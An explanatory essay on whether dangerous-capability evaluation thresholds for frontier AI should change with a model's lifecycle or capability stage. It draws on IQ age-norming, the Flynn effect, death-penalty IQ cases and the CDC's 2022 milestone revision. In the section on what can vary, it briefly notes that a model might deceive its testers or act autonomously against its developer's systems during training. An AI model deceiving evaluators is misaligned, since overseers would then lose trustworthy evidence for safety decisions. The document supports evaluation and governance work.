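# Should AI Evaluation Thresholds Change with a System's Stage of Development?

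## What it means for a threshold to depend on a stage

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. Companies and regulators set evaluation thresholds for the results. A model that scores above a threshold may need stronger safeguards or more testing, or its developer may have to stop work on it. Developers have to decide whether a threshold should stay the same as a system develops.

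Suppose a developer tests a model on the same 100 network-intrusion tasks midway through training, again before its own staff start using the model, and again before public release. The model solves 40 tasks each time. A fixed threshold is the same for every system at every stage, so the developer makes the same decision all three times. A stage-indexed threshold has a value, test or consequence that depends on the system's stage, so a score of 40 might lead to more testing midway through training and to no action before release.

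### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers produce one. They collect and clean the training data, then begin pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that contains a wide range of information. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Engineers then connect it to other software, including content filters, web access tools and "scaffolding", code that lets a model plan and act over many steps. Developers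 then deploy the model inside or outside the company and continue to update it. In practice, these steps overlap and repeat.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, while earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. A test at the end of pretraining therefore misses a good part of what the finished system can do.

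Internal use should be treated separately because the public sees little of it and it can last a long time. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April and released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. A model inside the company may have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Some staff may also work with versions that lack the usual safety filters, and outsiders can check little of this. Delaney and colleagues conclude that a developer should write a risk report and argue that the model is safe whenever it deploys a substantially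 more capable or riskier model internally.

The word "deploy" causes some confusion. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, found that "deploy" could in most cases mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. So a rule that requires testing "before deployment" might apply weeks or months earlier than a casual reader would expect.

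### From a test result to a decision

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, whether or not it would do it in ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its member developers' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Their methods include automated question sets that take days and controlled trials in which novices attempt technical tasks with and without a model's help. Much of the work goes into elicitation, which means bringing out everything a system can do. Testers use versions of the model that rarely refuse, give them tools, and try prompting methods a determined attacker might find. If they do this poorly, the score comes out too low.

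The score decides nothing until someone has said what it is for. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, connect tests to decisions in four steps, and illustrate them with an official who must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system:

1. Identify the decision and the people who will make it. In the example, experts analyse the results and then decide on deployment.
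2. Describe the threat. The official worries about software developers employed at critical infrastructure, with no background in cybersecurity, who might attack the networks they work on.
3. Pick out the ability that would make the critical difference, which here is moving from machine to machine inside a network while still running malicious code.
4. Set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. One candidate is doing all this with a high probability of escaping standard security software.

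The level in the last step is a capability threshold, a described ability at which a developer or regulator requires something more. Gekker and colleagues want it to be reasonably convenient to measure, to correspond strongly to the threat, and to be clear enough that experts who look at the results can agree whether the model has exceeded it. They insist that the parties settle the threshold while designing the test, not after the results are in. For that reason they rely mainly on capability thresholds and less on risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever ability causes it. Their advice allows a threshold to change with stage if the developer writes down the schedule of changes beforehand, but it doesn't allow a developer to loosen the standard for an early stage after seeing a bad result.

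A capability threshold is usually described in words, so testers also need a cut score, the test result that triggers a particular decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes an unusually simple cut score from the coding-model company Magic. If a Magic model exceeds 50% accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, the company must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before substantial further development or public deployment. A score above 50% is not dangerous in itself, but it marks the point at which dangerous abilities become worth testing for.

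### Two meanings of "stage"

Magic's rule depends on how capable its models have become. Other rules depend on where a model is in its production. Microsoft, for instance, runs an initial screening test during pretraining, after pretraining, and before deployment. "Stage" can refer to either kind of progress, and one can easily happen without the other.

A model's lifecycle stage is its position between early training and public release. Its capability stage is how capable it is relative to earlier and later systems. A small model on its release day is late in its lifecycle but low in capability, while a half-trained frontier model may already be the most capable system its developer owns. The Abu Dhabi company G42 has a rule based only on capability stage. The company presumes that a model is below a threshold if it does worse on the relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators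 have already placed definitively below that threshold.

The user's age is separate from the system's stage of development. A company might give a thirteen-year-old a more restricted chatbot than it gives an adult, but that restriction depends on who is using the system.

### Five things that can vary

An argument over whether "the threshold" should move may concern any of five things.

1. The tolerated risk is the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, place this choice in the planning step of risk management, ahead of any analysis of particular risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, makes acceptable risk a condition of proceeding with development, of placing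 a model on the market and of using it.
2. The capability threshold can vary because different abilities matter at different moments. Misuse by people with few resources typically requires wide deployment, so the Frontier Model Forum considers that developers can address it close to release. A model that acts autonomously in unexpected ways, or that deceives its testers, can cause trouble while it is still in the laboratory.
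3. The test and its cut score can vary because some tests do not suit an unfinished model. A benchmark may be uninformative before fine-tuning. During training, testers can follow perplexity instead, a measure of how well the model predicts the next piece of text.
4. The timing of tests can follow the calendar, the amount of training or the model's progress. The South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance has increased sixfold. The European Commission's chapter provides for lighter tests at trigger points that developers may define by time, training compute, development stage or user access, and for a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market.
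5. The kind of argument accepted as proof of safety can change as a model becomes more able. For a weak model, it may be enough that it scores below another model already judged safe. For an abler one, the developer may have to show that some practical barrier to harm still stands, and once the barriers have gone, that its safeguards work. A safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can rest on any of these grounds.

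### A numerical example

A developer can hold the tolerated risk and the capability threshold constant and still need a different cut score at each stage. The test of 100 intrusion tasks illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 60 of the tasks under full elicitation. The score on the day, *S*, falls short of what the model will be able to do before the next test. Part of this gap is ability that the testers failed to bring out, and part is improvement still to come. Let the gap follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The developer tolerates at most a 5% chance that the model reaches 60 before anyone tests it again. Since a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, the developer must act whenever

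*S* > 60 − *m* − 1.645*s*.

The gap is large and uncertain midway through training and small before release. The cut score in the table is the lowest whole number that satisfies the inequality.

| Time of test | Expected gap (*m*) | Standard deviation (*s*) | Cut score | Chance of reaching 60 after a score of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway through training | 20 | 10 | 24 | 50% |
| Before internal use | 6 | 5 | 46 | about 0.3% |
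| Before public release | 2 | 3 | 54 | practically nil |

The developer therefore has to act on a score of 40 midway through training but not on the two later occasions, although it is equally cautious throughout. If it had applied the release cut score of 54 at every stage, it would have continued training without further checks, even though the model had an even chance of becoming dangerous before the next test.

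The cut scores in the table are alert thresholds, which are set below a capability threshold to leave time to respond. The gap between the two, called the safety buffer, is 36 points midway through training and 6 before release. The European Commission's chapter requires a safety margin for similar reasons, and the margin must account for factors including capability improvements after the assessment and under-elicitation. Even a finished model needs some buffer. The Frontier Model Forum observes that users find better prompts and tools after a release, so abilities out of reach at launch may become accessible months later.

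The arithmetic is easy once *m* and *s* are known, but they are hard to estimate. Some developers test a snapshot of a model during training and use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within bounds. The Frontier Model Forum considers these techniques not yet reliable, however, and reports that developers make conservative estimates instead. If the estimate of the gap is poor, the cut score will be too, even if the developer chose its 5% carefully.

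In the example, a missed crossing is also equally harmful at every stage. If a missed crossing midway through training would do only a quarter of the damage, because few people can reach the model, the developer could tolerate a 20% chance of one for the same expected harm, and the midway cut score would rise from 24 to 32. Limited access therefore raises the early cut score while unfinished training lowers it, and which effect is larger depends on the ability in question. Limited public access does little to reduce the harm from a model that might act on its own against the developer's systems.

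### Scores that compare models and scores that apply a standard

All these cut scores assume a fixed danger point of 60 tasks, independent of how other models perform. Scores read this way are criterion-referenced, meaning they are measured against a set standard of performance rather than against a reference population, as norm-referenced scores are.

Developers use both kinds of standard, though under other names. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, testers might check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than earlier models already deemed safe to release. The earlier models serve as the reference population, so the score is norm-referenced. In a bottleneck assessment, testers might ask whether a model can enable a novice to carry out laboratory protocols. Experts believe a lack of this ability holds back biological attacks.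 The standard in this assessment stays the same regardless of how many other models meet it.

Norm-referenced comparison is quick and uses few resources, but it works only if testers compare models at similar stages of development. It can also miss gains that accumulate across models. When a model appears to be far from a threshold, testers may not look more closely at a modest gain over its predecessor, yet ten successive gains of 3 points add up to 30. Many developers guard against this by setting in advance an amount of improvement, or a length of time, after which they always carry out a fuller assessment.

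### Other names for the same question

Few writers use the term "stage-indexed thresholds." Much of the discussion is framed as a question of evaluation frequency, and people disagree about which policies count as addressing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, checks whether evaluation intervals are defined by fixed periods or by growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements). Meta's policy was to repeat evaluations typically as a model nears or completes training, which ties their timing to lifecycle stage. The paper gave Meta 0% on this item, while METR counted Meta among nine companies whose policies do address evaluation frequency.

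Work on early warning covers Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the light tests, or "leading indicators", that some developers run throughout training. Safety buffers and safety margins come up wherever a company ties safeguards to described abilities, as Anthropic has done since 2023, or reviews a model at several points between training and release, as OpenAI does. Staged release changes who has access instead of changing the score. A developer might open a model to vetted users first and admit more people as monitoring produces evidence.

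## Intelligence tests scored against age

Psychologists have used test scores that depend on a child's stage of development for more than a century. Counting thirteen coins is advanced for a four-year-old but ordinary by age nine, so a tester needs to know the child's age to interpret the result. Psychologists have accounted for age in several ways, each time deciding what to hold constant as children, and later whole populations, changed.

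### Tasks placed at an age

In 1905 Paris was preparing special schools for children who could not keep up in ordinary ones. The psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon wanted a way to identify these children without relying on parents, who might hide or exaggerate a child's difficulties. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) describes a series of short tests in rising order of difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In a slightly harder one, the examiner offered the child a piece of chocolate and a similar piece of wood. By comparing a child's results with those of normal children, the examiner could tell how many years ahead or behind the child was. Binet claimed only to rank children, because mental abilities cannot be added together as lengths can,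 and he declined to predict how a child would develop.

Three years later, in *The Development of Intelligence in the Child*, Binet and Simon (1908) assigned each task to an age, from three to thirteen, by which most children passed it.

| Task | Results by age | Age assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Count four coins | No child at three, half at four, nearly all at five | 5 |
| Show the right hand, then the left ear | No child at four, half at five, all at six | 6 |
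| Carry out three errands in order | Hardly any child at four, half at five, nearly all at six | 6 |
| Say what is missing from a drawing | Mostly wrong at six, mostly right at seven | 7 |

The examiner showed the child a picture and asked what was in it. The task was the same at ages three, seven and twelve, but the standard for passing rose with age. Three-year-olds had to list people and objects, seven-year-olds to describe what was happening, and twelve-year-olds to interpret the scene.

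To find a child's mental age, which they called the mental level, Binet and Simon took the highest age at which the child failed at most one task. They added one year if the child passed five harder tasks and two years if the child passed ten. In one school they examined two seven-year-old boys. The first passed all but one of the tasks for his age and eight harder ones, so his mental age was eight. The second failed every task for his age and had a mental age of five.

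Binet and Simon admitted that this rule was arbitrary and that another rule would have given quite different results. The ages assigned to the tasks were approximate too. Ten nine-year-olds succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts at the tasks for age nine, but also in 36 of 50 attempts at the tasks for age ten. The scale stopped at thirteen, so it could not show how far beyond that age a pupil who passed everything might be.

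### Dividing mental age by actual age

The second boy was two years behind at seven. A two-year delay is more serious in a child of five than in one of twelve, but a simple difference is the same for both. The German psychologist William Stern, who finished *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence* in October 1912, proposed dividing mental age by actual age instead. Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, explained that he wanted a number that would stay roughly constant for one person while the person's performance rose with age. Stern's own quotient averaged 1. Later users multiplied it by 100, as the textbook chapter *Early and Modern Tests of Mental Abilities* describes, which gives the familiar form:

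IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age.

The five-year-old who is two years behind now scores 60, and the twelve-year-old who is two years behind scores 83. A ten-year-old with a mental age of 12 scores 100 × 12/10 = 120.

The ratio does not work for adults, because test performance stops rising while age does not. Decroly's *At what Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?* reported American group tests in which the average soldier could not get beyond the tasks for children of 13 or 14. A person who reaches a mental age of 16 on time and stays there scores 100 at sixteen, 80 at twenty and 40 at forty (100 × 16/40), without losing any ability. That last score would suggest a severe disability in someone who may well be above average. Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test at Stanford University, avoided such scores by counting every adult as sixteen, but the formula then treated a twenty-year-old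 and a seventy-year-old as the same age.

Even among children, the same quotient can mean different things at different ages. Suppose that mental ages have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 year among five-year-olds and 1.5 years among ten-year-olds. The quotients then have standard deviations of 20 and 15 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 6.7% of the five-year-olds fall below 70, but only 2.3% of the ten-year-olds do. A school that offered extra help to children below 70 would select a share of its five-year-olds almost three times as large as its share of ten-year-olds.

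### Comparing people of the same age

The American psychologist David Wechsler dropped mental age and compared each person directly with others of the same age. His deviation score is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *x* is the person's raw score, *μ* is the average for the age group and *σ* is the age group's standard deviation. If forty-year-olds average 50 raw points with a standard deviation of 10, someone who earns 56 is 0.6 standard deviations above the average and scores 109. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below average at every age, and about 2.3% of each age group falls below it.

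An IQ scored against age gives a person's rank among people of the same age, so the same IQ can reflect different levels of ability at different ages. If raw scores average 50 at age twenty-five and 40 at age seventy, with a standard deviation of 10 at both ages, a raw score of 40 gives the younger person an IQ of 85 and the older person an IQ of 100. The IQ is useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient is ageing normally, but much less useful to an employer who needs someone able to do a particular job, since the two people performed equally well.

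The deviation score also requires a large reference sample at every age, because the tester has to estimate both *μ* and *σ*. Binet and Simon had tested a little over 300 people with their new scale, or about 27 per year of age if spread evenly over eleven ages. With *n* people in an age group, the standard error is 15/√*n* points for the average and about 15 × √(3/*n*) points for the line two standard deviations below it. The second error is 5 points for 27 people and 1.8 for 200. A small sample therefore gives a tolerable estimate of the average but a poor one of the tails, and decisions about disability depend on the lower tail.

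Even a large sample gives misleading norms if it comes from the wrong population. Binet and Simon emphasised that their subjects were working-class children, and Terman found that the Paris questions and age norms worked poorly in California, so he set new ones. The problem is harder for researchers who give children's scales to AI agents, because an agent has no age group.

### Why the norms go out of date

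Norms go out of date even within one country. During the twentieth century, people's raw scores rose from one generation to the next. This is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in American data in the 1980s. Researchers measure it by giving the same people two tests normed in different years. People usually score higher against the older norms, because those norms come from a population that did less well. To correct for the rise, publishers periodically re-norm a test by giving it to a new sample and setting that sample's average at 100.

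A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 285 studies of this kind, with 14,031 participants, and found an average gain of 2.31 points per decade (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 2.64). At that rate, norms that are twenty years old inflate a score by about 4.6 points (4.0 to 5.3). *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, a study of the newest Wechsler test for adults, gives the usual American figure as 3 points per decade, which would make the inflation 6 points.

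Someone who would score 70 against current norms therefore scores about 75 against norms from twenty years ago. If the whole distribution has moved up by 4.6 points and the cut score is 70, only people who would score below 65.4 on current norms still fall below the cut on the old ones. They make up about 1% of the population instead of 2.3%. More than half of the people the cut score was meant to identify now score above it, and many fall below it again when testers switch to the new edition.

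Graham (2001), citing Flynn, reports that the number of children classified as intellectually disabled fell from 8.8 million in 1947 to 2.6 million in 1972 because testers used obsolete norms. The 1947 figure is hard to accept as a count of actual classifications, since it would have been about 6% of the US population. Still, a decline is expected, because obsolete norms raise scores and so put fewer children below the cutoff.

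Testers cannot correct for rising IQ scores by subtracting a standard amount for every year. *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, which pooled 271 samples with almost four million people from 31 countries, found annual gains of 0.41 points on fluid tests, which ask people to reason about unfamiliar problems, and 0.21 points on crystallised tests, which draw on acquired knowledge. Over twenty years, those gains add up to 8.2 and 4.2 points. The gains were also larger for adults than for children and had shrunk in recent decades. *It Runs in the Family* cites evidence that the rise may be slowing or even reversing in parts of the world, so a correction that suited a test from 1980 may be too large for one from 2015.

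### The death penalty and a score of 70

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments prohibits executing people with intellectual disabilities. The Court largely left states to decide who qualifies. Many people accept an IQ of about 70 as a marker of intellectual disability, alongside difficulties in everyday life that began before adulthood, so a few points on a test can help decide whether a state may execute someone.

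Florida treated a score of 70 as a strict cutoff, so a prisoner who scored 71 could not present other evidence of disability. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014) the Court struck this rule down by five votes to four because it ignored measurement error. A person's scores would vary even if they could take the same test many times without learning from it. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a single score of 72 is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 67 to 77. The Court required states to let prisoners whose scores fall within the margin of error present further evidence, including evidence of how they cope with ordinary tasks.

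That ruling left open how to treat several scores from one person. Joseph Smith, a prisoner on Alabama's death row, had taken five tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. At the time of the crime, he did mathematics at a kindergarten level and read at a fourth-grade level, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. Experts who reviewed the same scores and records disagreed, according to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Lower federal courts found that Smith was intellectually disabled and set aside his death sentence. The appeals court relied on his everyday functioning as well as his scores, News From The States reported in *US Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate execution*.

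The statistical disagreement is over whether to consider Smith's scores singly or together. His lowest score, with a standard error of 2.5, has a range that easily includes 70. His five scores average 74.6, and if their errors are independent, averaging reduces the standard error to 1.1. The range is then roughly 72.4 to 76.8, which excludes 70. But averaging does not reduce an error that all the tests share. If, for illustration, all five tests had used norms twenty years old, subtracting 4.6 points to correct for the norms' age would bring the average to exactly 70.

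The Supreme Court agreed to consider how courts should treat multiple scores and heard argument in December 2025, but dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without answering the question. The vote was 5–4, as the disability organisation The Arc notes in *Hamm v. Smith Explained*, and it left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists whether and how states may consider multiple scores among the questions the Court has not resolved.

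When a statute sets an IQ cutoff of 70, the ability needed to clear it depends on when the test was normed. If the norms are kept current, about 2.3% of each generation falls below the cutoff, and the ability needed to clear it rises as the population improves. If the norms are old, the required ability stays the same and the share of people below it shrinks. One could defend old norms by arguing that a person's capacity to understand a crime doesn't decline because other people have become better at tests. However, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cautions that higher scores do not mean that younger generations are "smarter" in practice. Intellectual disability is also a judgement about how someone manages among contemporaries, which favours recent norms. Whichever norms are preferable, a statute that specifies only the score leaves part of the decision to whoever chooses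 the edition of the test.

### Putting tests for different ages on one scale

Deviation scores cannot show how much more a twelve-year-old can do than an eight-year-old, because the average is set at 100 for both ages. Testers also cannot give both children the same questions, because most would be too hard for the younger child or too easy for the older one. They can instead give each age its own test, include some questions in both, and use those shared questions to put both tests on one scale.

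Item response theory provides the mathematics. It places people and questions on the same scale, so that a person's ability *θ* and a question's difficulty *b* are in the same units. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *θ*)),

where exp(*y*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *y*. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

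Suppose testers analyse a test for eight-year-olds and a test for twelve-year-olds separately, setting each group's average ability at zero. Three questions appear in both tests.

| Shared question | Difficulty among eight-year-olds | Difficulty among twelve-year-olds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −1.7 | 2.1 |
| B | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 |

The questions are identical, so the differences come from the tests' different zero points. The differences average 2.0, so the testers add 2.0 to every ability and difficulty from the older children's test. The average twelve-year-old is now at 2.0 and the average eight-year-old at 0. The older child has a 73% chance of answering question B correctly, and the younger child has a 27% chance.

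Testers can use the same measurements on the joint scale to set either a criterion-referenced threshold, which is fixed across ages, or a norm-referenced one, which is set relative to each age group. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. About 7% of eight-year-olds and 69% of twelve-year-olds would exceed a fixed threshold of 1.5. A threshold that picks out the lowest 2.3% at each age would be −2 for the younger group and 0 for the older one.

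The link's accuracy depends on the shared questions. If schools teach the method for question C at age ten, its difference might be 3.5 instead of 1.9, and the average would overstate how much general ability had grown. Testers remove questions that shift by an unusual amount from the link. They also have to assume that both tests measure the same ability, which is doubtful when the easiest tasks involve following a flame and the hardest involve defining abstract words. Errors also accumulate over a long chain. If each link from one age to the next has an independent standard error of 0.1, the nine links from age three to age twelve have a combined standard error of 0.3.

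## Milestone checklists for young children

Like Binet and Simon, paediatricians assign each task to an age, but they start with much younger children and use the results only to decide which children to examine further. In the United States they work in three steps, which Lipkin and Macias (2020) set out for the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) in *Promoting Optimal Development*.

1. Surveillance happens at every routine check-up. The doctor asks what worries the parents, takes a history, examines the child and considers risks such as premature birth. A milestone checklist, which names things that children can usually do by a given age, supports this step.
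2. Screening uses a standardised test that researchers have validated. Parents can fill it in and office staff can score it. Every child should have a general screen at 9, 18 and 30 months and an autism screen at 18 and 24 months. Doctors should also screen any child whose development worries them or the parents.
3. Evaluation is a full assessment, often by several specialists, to find out which disorder the child has, if any.

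A missed milestone or a worrying screening result prompts a closer look, as reaching an alert threshold does for an AI model. Neither is a diagnosis, but a child does not need one to enter early intervention, which provides therapy and family support.

Doctors repeat the process because a child can pass at one age and fall behind at another, especially in skills that develop later, such as language. If surveillance raises a concern that the screening test does not confirm, Lipkin and Macias recommend an early return visit. The checklist tasks change from visit to visit, but a missed task should lead to the same response at every age.

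### The 2022 revision

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has published free milestone checklists since 2004. It adapted the first ones from a handbook for parents, relying mainly on clinical opinion. Milestone lists often give the age by which about half of children can do something, so a parent whose child misses such an item can reasonably wait. But parents of children with disabilities told the CDC that they had lost time because people advised them to wait.

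The CDC therefore funded the AAP to convene eight experts. *Evidence-Informed Milestones for Developmental Surveillance Tools*, by Zubler, Wiggins and colleagues, describes their work. The experts decided that each checklist should include only items that at least 75% of children would be expected to do by that age. They rejected 50% because missing an item that only half of children can do gives a doctor little reason to act. They also rejected 85% and 90% because those thresholds would have denied too many at-risk children the chance of an extra screening. Binet and Simon's task of counting four coins would belong at age four under a 50% rule and at age five under the 75% rule.

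The experts also wanted items that parents could easily observe at home, written in plain words and without vague terms such as "begins". They added checklists at 15 and 30 months to match the schedule of check-ups. A literature search produced 1,027 articles, of which 34 were usable and 24 contained normative data (measurements of when children in a sample acquire a skill). The experts also consulted screening tests and published clinical opinion, and they included an item only if all eight agreed.

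| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 10 | 12 |
| Milestones | 216 | 159 |
| Average per checklist | 22 | 13 |
| Separate warning signs | 77 | 0 |

Normative data supported 127 of the 159 milestones, though for 32 of these the data came from a single source. The remaining 32 milestones were based on screening tools and opinion. Social and emotional skills, which help doctors recognise autism, had the least evidence. About 60% of these milestones had at most one normative source, while 68% of the motor milestones had three or more.

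The old lists had no uniform standard, although news coverage described the change as a move from milestones that 50% of children meet to ones that 75% meet. The experts kept 94 old milestones and left about two-thirds of them at the same age, so they must have judged that at least 75% of children already met those by that age. They moved 21 to older ages and 10 to younger ones.

The new standard also varies between items, because each item has to be assigned to a particular check-up. Zubler and colleagues give the example of a skill that 50% of children have at 11 months and 90% at 16 months, which they would place at 15 months. If the ages at which children acquire the skill follow a normal distribution, 75% have it by about 13.6 months and 85% by 15 months, which makes 85% the working threshold for this item.

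The old lists also gave parents two thresholds, since they printed warning signs alongside the milestones. The experts dropped the warning signs because a missed 75% milestone now calls for a similar response. Of the 77 old signs, 59 have a counterpart among the new milestones.

### Objections and replies

Specialists disagreed about whether the revision would speed up or delay help for children. Disability Scoop's *Changes To CDC’s Developmental Milestone Checklists Met With Skepticism* (2022) gives the example of a child who has not started to talk. The old checklist would have raised a concern at 12 months, and the new one does so at 15. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association warned that such changes could slow or prevent referrals. Paul Lipkin, who worked on the revision, expected more referrals, because the old 50% threshold had encouraged doctors and families to wait. CHOP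 PolicyLab's *No More Watchful Waiting for Developmental Delays* makes the same case, arguing that when a child misses an item now, the doctor knows that most children of that age can already do it.

Both predictions could come true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 children miss an item at 12 months and doctors refer 10% of them, which makes 50 referrals. At 15 months only 250 miss it, but doctors take a miss more seriously and refer 40%, which makes 100 referrals, each three months later. If doctors referred only 15% at 15 months, there would be about 38 referrals, fewer than at 12 months and still later. The outcome depends on how doctors respond. Zubler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether these checklists, or others, lead to appropriate screening or earlier identification.

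The CDC replied to ASHA that the checklists are aids to conversation, not standards or screening tests, and should not affect who qualifies for services. It added that every child should still have the routine screens, but many do not get them. In AAP surveys cited by Lipkin and Macias, paediatricians' reported screening rate rose from 23% in 2002 to 63% in 2016. *Occupational therapy's role in promoting the “Learn the Signs. Act Early.” developmental monitoring program* puts the rate at only 30% of children, based on parents' reports. If a child's doctor skips the screen, a missed milestone may be the only prompt to check further.

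ASHA also objected that it had no part in the revision. The CDC answered that one of the experts had trained as a speech-language pathologist before becoming a paediatrician. That is weak evidence that the milestones are right, since experts with the right training can still put one at the wrong age.

Much of the criticism concerned one item, which expects a child to say about 50 words at 30 months. In *More on the CDC Developmental Milestones*, Oster looked for the item's source and could not find one. One study that Zubler and colleagues cite followed 40 children, who reached 50 words at 18 months on average (range 13 to 21 months). Michael Frank, who runs a database of children's vocabularies, gave Oster figures that put a 30-month-old with only 50 words well below the 10th percentile. If those figures are right, more than 90% of children pass the item. The experts had rejected thresholds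 of that kind as too likely to miss children at risk.

Frank partly defended the item. His figures come from parents who tick words on a long list, whereas a parent at a check-up has to estimate from memory and usually guesses too low. For the item to pick out the lowest quarter of children, who know up to about 300 words, parents would have to undercount by a factor of six. Oster found no support in the data for a factor of six.

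Speech-language pathologists whom Oster consulted also thought the items were in the wrong order. The CDC expects two-word phrases at 24 months, six months before it expects 50 words, yet children rarely combine words before they know 50. In one study cited by Zubler and colleagues, who revised the checklists, only 1.3% of children with fewer than 50 words combined words often. Zubler and colleagues told Oster that normative data on single milestones were hard to find, that they had also used clinical opinion, and that new evidence could lead them to reconsider an item's age.

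A later Brazilian study supports the critics on vocabulary. In *Lexical repertoire of 24 and 30-month-old children speaking Brazilian portuguese*, Providello, Carrilho and colleagues (2024) asked the parents of 30 children to tick words on a list of 421. The median was 283 words at 24 months and 401 at 30 months. The researchers argue that the CDC's 50-word item could delay referrals, but they did not measure referrals. They also excluded children with signs of a developmental disorder, so the study shows that typical children pass 50 words early, but not how many children in the whole population would miss the item.

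Two other complaints had clearer answers. Physical therapists objected to the removal of crawling from the checklists, and the reply was that researchers define crawling inconsistently and disagree about when it should appear. Some critics suspected that the CDC had lowered its expectations because of the pandemic, but the experts met between January and September 2019, before the pandemic began.

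### How many alarms are right

A screening test can miss a child who has a delay, or it can raise a false alarm about a child who has none. Four measures describe how often each happens:

- Sensitivity is the share of affected children who get a positive result, meaning one that raises concern.
- Specificity is the share of unaffected children who get a negative result.
- Positive predictive value is the share of children with a positive result who are affected.
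- Negative predictive value is the share of children with a negative result who are unaffected.

Suppose doctors screen 1,000 children, 10% of whom have a delay, with a test that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%. Positive results go to 80 of the 100 children with a delay and 135 (15%) of the 900 without one. Of these 215 positive results, 80, or 37%, are correct. The table repeats the calculation for a group in which only 2% of children have a delay.

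| | 10% affected | 2% affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affected children | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Missed children | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 135 | 147 |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 10% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.5% | 99.5% |

The test and its cut score are the same in both columns, but an alarm in the second group is much less likely to be right. Unaffected children outnumber affected ones by 49 to 1 there, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. If *p* is the share of children who are affected,

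positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)).

Zubler and colleagues report that one in six children has a developmental delay or disability. At that rate, about 52% of the children this test flags would have one. The same formula applies when a developer tests AI models for a dangerous ability that few of them have.

Surveillance raises the predictive value of the screening test that follows it. If 200 children have missed milestones and 30% of them are affected, a test that is as accurate for them as for other children would produce 48 true positives and 21 false positives, so about 70% of the positive results would be correct. A doctor should therefore take a positive result more seriously in a child who has already missed milestones than in one tested only because of a routine visit.

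### Moving the cut-off

A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on where its designers set the cut score. A stricter cut score produces fewer false alarms but misses more affected children. Moving a milestone to an older age has the same effect, and children who do miss the milestone are also identified later.

Take the skill that half of children have at 11 months and 90% at 16 months, and treat those figures as describing unaffected children. Suppose that affected children acquire the skill at 18 months on average, with a standard deviation of 4 months. For 1,000 children, of whom 100 are affected, the age of the checklist makes this difference:

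| Age at which the item appears | Affected children who miss it | Affected children who pass | Unaffected children who miss it | Share of misses that come from affected children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 93 | 7 | 359 | 21% |
| 15 months | 77 | 23 | 137 | 36% |
| 18 months | 50 | 50 | 33 | 60% |

Moving the item from 12 to 15 months prevents 222 false alarms, but 16 more affected children pass because they have learned this one skill by 15 months, though they are still behind in general. That is about 14 false alarms avoided for each additional child missed. The 77 affected children who still fail the item come to the doctor's attention three months later than they could have.

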